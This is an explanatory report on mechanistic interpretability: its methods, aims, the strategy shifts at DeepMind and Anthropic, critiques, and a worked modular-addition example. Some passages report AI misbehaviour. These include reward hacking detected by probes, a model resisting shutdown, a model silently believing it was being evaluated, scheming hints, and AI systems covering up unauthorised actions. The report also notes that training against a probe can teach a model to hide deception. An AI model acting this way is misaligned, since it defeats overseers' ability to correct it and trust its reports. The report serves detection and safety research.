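# Mechanistic interpretability as a research programme: its aims, its relation to explaining human cognition, and its scientific status

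## What mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce it. A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic with a very large store of numbers. An automatic training process gradually adjusts those numbers until the network does well on a large set of examples, so the people who train a network usually do not know how it works. The field got its name around 2020 from a group at OpenAI that was studying image-recognition networks. Most of its research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

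### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write an answer, the surrounding software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, its embedding, and this list starts off a running sum for that position in the text. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The text then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer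 computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. With *h* for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this:

$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Since every step is an addition, the final sum equals the embedding plus each layer's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as central because it lets a researcher ask how much each part added to a given prediction.

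The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and those before it, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies over a blend of the tokens' information in those proportions. One pair of matrices determines which tokens the head draws on, and another determines what it copies.

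The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple function to each entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

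All the matrices consist of weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The numbers the network computes from a particular input are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

Elhage and colleagues showed what such parts can do in small models without MLPs, starting with a model that has no layers. Its prediction can depend only on the current token, so the best it can do is store which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention lets earlier tokens affect the prediction too. With two layers, a new kind of part appears, which they named the induction head. In the sequence "ABABA", for example, a head in the first layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. At the final "A", a head in the second layer gives most of its attention to positions whose record is "A". Those positions hold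 "B", so the head copies "B" forward and the model predicts "B". The same two steps will continue a repeated sequence of any tokens.

### Why having every weight is not enough

Anyone with a model's files can inspect every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that this access does not by itself explain how the network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. But after training, a researcher with access to every weight and operation still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

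Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to the work of a programmer who has only a program's compiled binary, the file that a processor runs, and tries to recover readable source code from it. The field still uses this comparison, but it is imperfect because researchers studying a network cannot be sure, as a reverse engineer can, that a readable program ever existed. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, remarked in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between.

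The comparison does explain why weights alone reveal so little. Olah (2022) observed in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the line *y = x + 5* means nothing to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* stand for. Similarly, a weight fixes how strongly one activation affects another, but it is uninformative until someone works out what the two activations stand for. Trying out inputs does not solve the problem either, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

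Researchers recovered something like source code for one small network, a case cited in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The network had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. It turned each number into an angle, stored as a sine and a cosine, and combined the angles through identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. A reader who knows this can follow the computation without looking at the weights.

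AI models can now try to read a neural network's weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a setting in which a language model receives another network's weights as plain text but cannot run the network. In a follow-up, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model reliably worked out the layout of simple games from about 17,000 weights. It missed much of what the networks did, such as which action whacks the mole in a Whac-A-Mole game. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B found that game's three-by-three grid in only 3 of 10 runs. Interpretability researchers have an easier job because they can run the network, watch its activations and change them.

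### Features, circuits and the basic tools

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They found an intermediate step at which the model represents Texas, and they could manipulate that step.

"Texas" here is a feature, a property that the network represents. Researchers also use "feature" for the item inside the network that represents it. This item may be one neuron or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the two with terms from philosophy, calling the property the content and the internal item its vehicle. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that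 carries out a computation. In the example, it would contain the parts that lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" and those that combine "Texas" with "capital" to give "Austin".

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A researcher could record activations on thousands of prompts, half of them about places in Texas, and train a probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe also succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

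Ablation, patching and steering all interfere with the network while it runs. Ablation removes an activation or holds it fixed, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. If "Austin" becomes less likely when a researcher ablates the "Texas" direction, the prediction depended on that direction. Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. A researcher might replace Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, save the activations at the step where the state should appear, and insert them into the Dallas run. If the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, that would show that those activations carry the identity of the state. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. If a researcher adds enough of the "Texas" direction while the model writes about gardening, the text may start to mention Texas.

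Sharkey and colleagues fit such tools into a cycle of dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description.

### The founding claims

The programme began by studying networks that process images. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and drew its examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different models and tasks ("universality"). Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong.

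Olah and colleagues' best example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation, and together cover the full circle. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, its response gradually faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond. The weights also fit this interpretation. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier curve neuron to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along a curve. When the researchers set weights by hand to follow this scheme, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence about one feature and one circuit near the input of one network, though the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit.

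Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several different things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network fits in more features by spreading them over shared neurons.

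They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, having found curve neurons in each of several vision networks they examined. The evidence has since grown, but unevenly. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of the claim, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms. They find less support for a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. If only the weak form holds, a complete account of one model may not apply to another. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

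### Narrow and broad uses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output, dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time, though doubts about them were growing. The distinction became harder to maintain when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, because specialists in natural language processing had been looking inside those models since about 2016, with probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons. Many of the newcomers worried that advanced AI might threaten human existence, and they mostly published on blogs and forums. The older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing its methods.

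Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability" that came out of this history. The narrow technical use covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network that help explain how input becomes output. The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations. The narrow cultural use covers whatever the newer community produces, and the broad cultural use covers all interpretability research.

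Some researchers would narrow the technical meaning further, to explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads above would not qualify, because it does not explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about things that really exist in the network. Barez and colleagues require research to engage with the model's internals and to base its causal claims on interventions. By their standard, a probe alone is not mechanistic, but it can become so once someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour.

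From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" in its broad technical sense, which is close to how Williams and colleagues use it. The cultural senses depend more on who did the work than on what the work is. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a popular 2022 guide in which the researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded a well-known paper that used it to edit a model. The narrow technical sense has more to recommend it, but it would settle by definition which methods uncover causes, and that question needs evidence. The drawback of the broad sense is that it covers both probes and ablations, which support very different conclusions.

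### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

Even in its broad sense, mechanistic interpretability is only one branch of the effort to make AI less opaque. Much of that effort is meant for non-specialists. For example, someone whose loan application a bank's software has rejected may want to know which entries on the form counted against them. Methods such as SHAP and LIME can help by estimating how much each input contributed to an output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe this as explaining why a system gave its output, as opposed to how it works inside. Williams and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability by its audience. They say it produces explanations for theorists, who form hypotheses about a network, test them by experiment and revise them. Such explanations can hold up in experiments without being of any use to the loan applicant.

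Another branch avoids the problem by building models that people can follow from the start. In a small decision tree, for example, a reader can trace each decision through the tree. Concept bottleneck models are neural networks whose designers choose a list of human concepts in advance and force the computation to pass through them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually study a network produced by ordinary training and have to discover which concepts, if any, it uses.

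The border is not sharp, because some researchers now train networks under constraints, such as holding most weights at zero, to make circuits easier to find. Barez and colleagues class these networks as interpretable by design but distinguish them from concept bottleneck models, because the constraint applies only to the network's structure and researchers must still investigate what the network represents.

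## What the research is meant to achieve

Researchers study the inner workings of neural networks for several reasons, and the reason determines how much they have to explain and how sure they have to be. A scientist can learn something about how language models reason in steps from the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but that account is of little use to someone who has to certify that the model never deceives its users.

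### Five aims

The most demanding aim is complete reverse engineering: specifying everything a network computes, ideally in a form as explicit as a program. The specification would have to cover every part of the network on every input, including the small weights that Olah and colleagues left unexplained in their curve circuit. Even supporters find it hard to say when the work would be finished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding". One reader replied that the goal is unattainable because nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader argued that taking one question at a time would not solve the problem, because a perfect answer to any question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

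Assurance that a model is safe requires showing that it lacks some dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. This doesn't require a full account of the model, including details such as how it finds rhymes, but it does require ruling out deception everywhere, even in the parts nobody has explained. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, interviewing Neel Nanda in July 2025, suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), "but failure to do so tells us little." That failure would be more informative if researchers knew how often their methods miss a real problem. They can estimate this by training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether investigators find it,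 though a goal that arose by accident might leave different traces.

Monitoring is easier, because a monitor only has to raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, gives an example in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means cheating by getting the reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it as the model runs. Such a probe must have a low error rate to be useful, but nobody has to explain how the model came to cheat. Without that explanation, though, it is hard to predict when the signal will stop working.

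In diagnosis, researchers look for the cause of one piece of behaviour, so they only have to decide between a few candidate explanations. Nanda described a case to Wiblin in which a model working through maths problems sometimes stopped itself from being shut down before it had finished. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, so they did not need to look inside the network.

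A model's written reasoning can leave out the cause of its behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for such cases. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the texts indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so. The researchers confirmed these findings by independent methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward the texts for being true.

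Another aim is scientific knowledge of how learned systems work. Nanda compared this to biology in the interview with Wiblin. Evolution puts organisms under no pressure to be understandable, but biologists have still learned a great deal about them. They have done so without a complete account of any organism, so gaps in understanding matter less for this aim than for assurance. It matters more that findings generalise, so this aim depends on how far the universality claim holds.

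Researchers also hope to learn things from models that people don't yet know. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those concepts. This aim may require the least certainty about how the network works, because people can test what they extract independently of the network. For example, a chess idea that helps players win is useful even if the researchers have misdescribed how AlphaZero uses it.

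### The argument from urgency

In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal of something like a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Amodei bet that the field could get there in five to ten years. That might be too late, because Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Amodei therefore called for more people to work on interpretability and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

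A scan that finds most problems would be closer to a very good diagnostic test than to complete reverse engineering or assurance in the strict sense. If powerful AI is only a few years off, that is a reason to put more effort into interpretability, but also to prefer methods that will work within that time.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team would instead work on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turns out well. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. Nanda and colleagues said they would not call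 this broader programme mechanistic interpretability and did not much care about the label.

They gave two kinds of reason. One was that the models had changed. Newer models cheat on tasks, behave differently when they recognise a test and show hints of scheming, so researchers can now study dangers that they could previously only imagine. The other reason was disappointment with the ambitious work, their own included, and here Google DeepMind listed specific obstacles:

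- Superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers, makes it hard to find the parts.
- Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for separating overlapping features, reproduce a network's activations only approximately, and the remaining error shows no sign of going away.
- Networks often repair themselves. When a researcher ablates one part, later parts compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the ablated part was doing.
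- Models increasingly work as agents, which write long chains of reasoning, call other software and respond to the results. The algorithm to explain then extends over many runs of the network.
- Networks built to be interpretable from the start remain too expensive to replace the most capable models.

Researchers have met all of these difficulties in practice, but none proves that the goal is impossible. The team said it could not rule out success with more time and investment, and called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several".

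In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) said the field had fixed on fully reverse engineering a model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there." But Nanda had already told Wiblin that nobody should expect that kind of confidence from interpretability or any other single area of safety research, and that developers would have to layer several imperfect safeguards. Accepting this removes the main practical reason for insisting on a complete account. It also makes a method that finds deception with moderate reliability worth having, which leads fairly naturally to the pragmatic approach.

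Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at several levels of abstraction.

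Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for the research than with disappointment. First, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the easy diagnosis used in the shutdown case will work less often, and researchers will have to read models' activations instead. Second, AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

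### The case for complete understanding

Gao wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in response to the view that the ambitious programme was dead. The essay compares two ways of finding a bug in a program: printing a few values at a time and guessing what happens between them, or using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state. Programmers who switch to the debugger often discover wrong assumptions they had not noticed making. Gao expects interpretability to bring a similar benefit when a model's behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, as when the model may be scheming.

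Gao also argues that future models will probably be very different from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If researchers understand why it works, they have a better chance of knowing which changes would break it.

A reader of the essay added a third argument, that using a signal tends to make it less reliable. If a developer trains models until a deception probe stops firing, the training may remove the deception, or it may teach the model to represent deception in a way the probe misses. This is a serious problem for monitoring, though the reader acknowledged that developers can slow it down, for example by using the signal to choose between methods without training against it. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause directly and would depend less on the probe.

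The best evidence of progress towards the ambitious aim comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which almost all of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then chose a simple task and removed as many parts of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on that task.

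One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. A reader can follow every step of the circuit that remained. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

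*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares such circuits with a well-known one from 2022 that lets a small language model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels (separate numbers it computes), and its discoverers did not try to explain the MLPs. The sparse models' circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao and colleagues also tested them more strictly, by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole range of training text. The usual practice is to average only over examples of the task.

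The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be simple. Gao admits this and guesses that the method will extend to existing models. The essay also describes other limits. Neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, so the researchers have explained some behaviours but not a whole model. For a given size, sparser models are also less capable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao does not expect sparse training to reach the most capable models, but hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, would reveal recurring patterns that make the next model easier to explain.

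Gao and the Google DeepMind team also disagree about how to tell whether such work is succeeding. The DeepMind team wants to judge it by how much it helps with practical tasks, while Gao would apply increasingly strict tests to the explanations themselves. Gao notes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. These scores show how far away the goal is, and Gao takes them to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress.

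*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, warns that judging research by its practical use tends to displace the aim of understanding. If a method has to beat simpler rivals on a task, the methods that do so survive whether or not they produce understanding. The critique's example is the tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, which turns activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given text, and the model that writes the text may invent things.

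Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned the planning behind the new approach in a reply to the DeepMind team. Ngo argued that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that people can almost never say in advance how the biggest ones will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. Ngo worried that researchers who reason about impact this way will stop trying for such discoveries.

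The Google DeepMind researchers had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs, and they want some researchers to pursue it. But they think the next researcher to join the field or change direction will usually achieve more on practical problems. Most researchers enjoy basic science, so they expect the field to do more of it than its value justifies. They also say that exploration should come with regular checks, because it is hard to know which difficult ideas deserve persistence.

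This answer narrows the disagreement a good deal, since both sides want a mixture. But it includes no measurement of how much basic science the field was doing or what that work was worth. The argument is also about what one more researcher should do, so it weakens as people act on it. It is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction.

### Do complex systems resist this kind of explanation?

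Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that the field has produced little after years of effort because it wrongly assumes that researchers can explain a large network by working upwards from its small parts. Meteorologists do not forecast storms by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see neural networks as complex systems like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interactions.

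Hendrycks and Hiscott also noted that a large model can take up a terabyte, and that much of what it has learned may consist of countless weak associations and exceptions. They argued that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of these. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable, such as honesty, and studying how these patterns affect behaviour.

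Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism rests on a misunderstanding of what a mechanism is. Biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and often find one mechanism inside another. One neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger process, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the lower-level one is no more real than the higher-level one. Which level matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals. On this view, the top-down research that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer can be part of the search for mechanisms.

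The reply shows that mechanistic explanation does not have to begin with the smallest parts. It does not address whether researchers can find, in large models, higher-level mechanisms that are simple enough to understand and accurate enough to rely on. A higher-level explanation is shorter because it leaves out detail, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size was that the detail may matter.

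Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more hopeful that the research is feasible. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged by that harder task. This is a fair point about a single pass through a network, which researchers can repeat exactly, as often as they like. It applies less well to an agent that samples its words at random and acts on websites and other software, the kind of system DeepMind's team found hardest to explain.

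One of the obstacles on DeepMind's list may also be smaller than it seemed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons in modern models are understandable after all. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that this claim interested Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. But even a reliable description of every neuron would not explain how millions of them work together, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think these interactions will prevent researchers from understanding models this way.

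How much this uncertainty matters depends on the aim. Monitoring can rely on a high-level pattern that has exceptions, as long as they are rare and other safeguards catch some of them. Assurance requires showing that none of the omitted detail can produce the dangerous behaviour, which may take much of the low-level work that the high-level explanation was supposed to avoid.

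## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott objected that an explanation short enough to grasp may leave out detail that matters. To judge this objection, we need some idea of what a mechanistic explanation must contain. Philosophers of science developed the new mechanist account to answer that question, mostly with biology in mind, and several of them now apply it to neural networks.

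### Parts and what they do

The most widely used definition comes from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do to bring about change. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation covers where the parts are, in what order they act and how fast. The signal would not get across if the two cells were too far apart.

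A mechanism is regular if it usually works in the same way under the same conditions. A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If a researcher draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can identify that activity, part of the process remains unexplained.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. They describe how scientists use the idea, so their definitions list things to look for and will not settle every borderline case.

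### Laws, predictions and interventions

An older tradition held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a general law. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts this with mechanistic explanation, using the example of a metal rod that gets longer when heated. The law-based explanation is that all metals expand when heated. The mechanistic explanation is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them. The law is true and useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain how heat lengthens the rod. Biologists also often have no law to use. Machamer and colleagues point out, for example, that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA.

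A model can also predict well without identifying any cause. Reports of shark attacks may help predict ice cream sales, because hot weather brings people to the beach and makes them want ice cream. But preventing the attacks would not reduce sales.

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around this kind of question in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, explaining something means knowing how it would have been different if someone had intervened on its causes. X is a cause of Y if some ideal intervention on X, meaning one that affects Y only through X, would change Y. A precise causal claim gives a function *f* such that setting X to *x* makes Y equal to *f*(*x*), so it also covers situations that nobody has yet observed.

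### Deciding which parts belong

A roundworm backs away when a researcher taps it on the head. Touch-sensitive neurons turn the tap into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract. Most of the worm's other parts have little to do with this, so researchers need a way to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. Carl Craver proposed one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), under the name mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as three conditions that are together sufficient:

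- The entity is a part of the whole.
- Some change to the part's activity changes what the whole does.
- Some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity.

A touch neuron counts as part of the mechanism if silencing it stops the worm from backing away and tapping the worm makes the neuron fire. A neuron that fires at every tap doesn't count if silencing it leaves the movement unchanged.

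Critics called this incoherent. The worm's backing away consists partly of the neuron's firing, so nobody can change one while leaving the other alone, as an ideal intervention requires. Craver and colleagues agree that a whole cannot act on its own parts, and have revised the criterion to treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input (the tap) to an output (the movement). A researcher changes the input and observes the part in one experiment, and changes the part and observes the output in a matching one. Together these experiments show that the part lies on a causal path between input and output. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the revision does not save the theory. The revised experiments are at least easy to carry out on a neural network, where the input, the internal steps and the output come in a fixed order.

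Philosophers call an incomplete description of a mechanism a mechanism sketch, and many sketches are useful. The 2022 account of how a small language model completes a sentence with "Mary" is a sketch, because it identifies the attention heads involved but does not explain the MLPs. Williams and colleagues point out that studying behaviour can suggest sketches, since a model's mistakes in unusual cases may fit one algorithm and not another.

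### A network that adds on a clock with 113 hours

The clock-face addition network mentioned earlier is simple enough to check against these standards. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. On a clock with hours from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network reads the numbers *a* and *b* and an equals sign, then scores every possible answer *c*.

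It does this with waves. Each wave has a frequency *k*, and *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 is the angle by which it advances when a number goes up by one. At a given frequency, the number *a* therefore has the angle α = *w*ₖ*a*, and *b* has the angle β = *w*ₖ*b*. The embedding turns *a* into cos α and sin α, and *b* into cos β and sin β. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

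$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Finally, the output weights compare the result with each possible answer *c*, which has the angle γ = *w*ₖ*c*:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The score for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies the network uses. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if *c* is the right answer.

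The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add 100 and 20 at frequency 14, it first turns the numbers into angles. After removing whole turns, these are 140.2° for 100 and 172.0° for 20. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for the first angle, and −0.99 and 0.14 for the second. The identities then give:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.77)(-0.99) - (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67$$

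$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = (0.64)(-0.99) + (-0.77)(0.14) = -0.74$$

The answer 7 has the angle 312.2°, whose cosine and sine are also 0.67 and −0.74. Its score is therefore 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 apart from rounding.

The wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 at this frequency, so the network could hardly distinguish it from the correct answer unless it made its scores enormous. The other frequencies solve this problem, as the table shows for two wrong answers. For simplicity, the totals give every frequency equal weight.

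| Frequency | *c* = 7 (correct) | *c* = 15 | *c* = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

### Checking the explanation against the philosophy

This account has a clear start and finish, and the researchers found parts of the network that carry out its steps. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple combination of waves at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The output weights use ten directions from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The formula explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' contribution along each direction.

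The activities are harder to identify. The identities require the network to multiply one activation by another, but a weight can only multiply an activation by a fixed number. Attention heads can multiply activations because they scale the information they copy by a proportion that depends on the input. Two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. At the other three frequencies, the products have to come from the MLP, whose neurons only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations fit the products, but did not derive how the neurons produce them, so by the standard of Machamer and colleagues the explanation leaves out an activity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how a trained network uses its waves to add, though in a simpler network without attention.

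The experiments Craver asks for give clear results. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the network's error, while removing them and keeping everything else made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Changing the input also changes the activity along these directions, as the formula predicts. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network barely use. It varies with the input like the others, but removing it from the final scores does not worsen the network's performance, so it fails the second condition and is not part of the mechanism.

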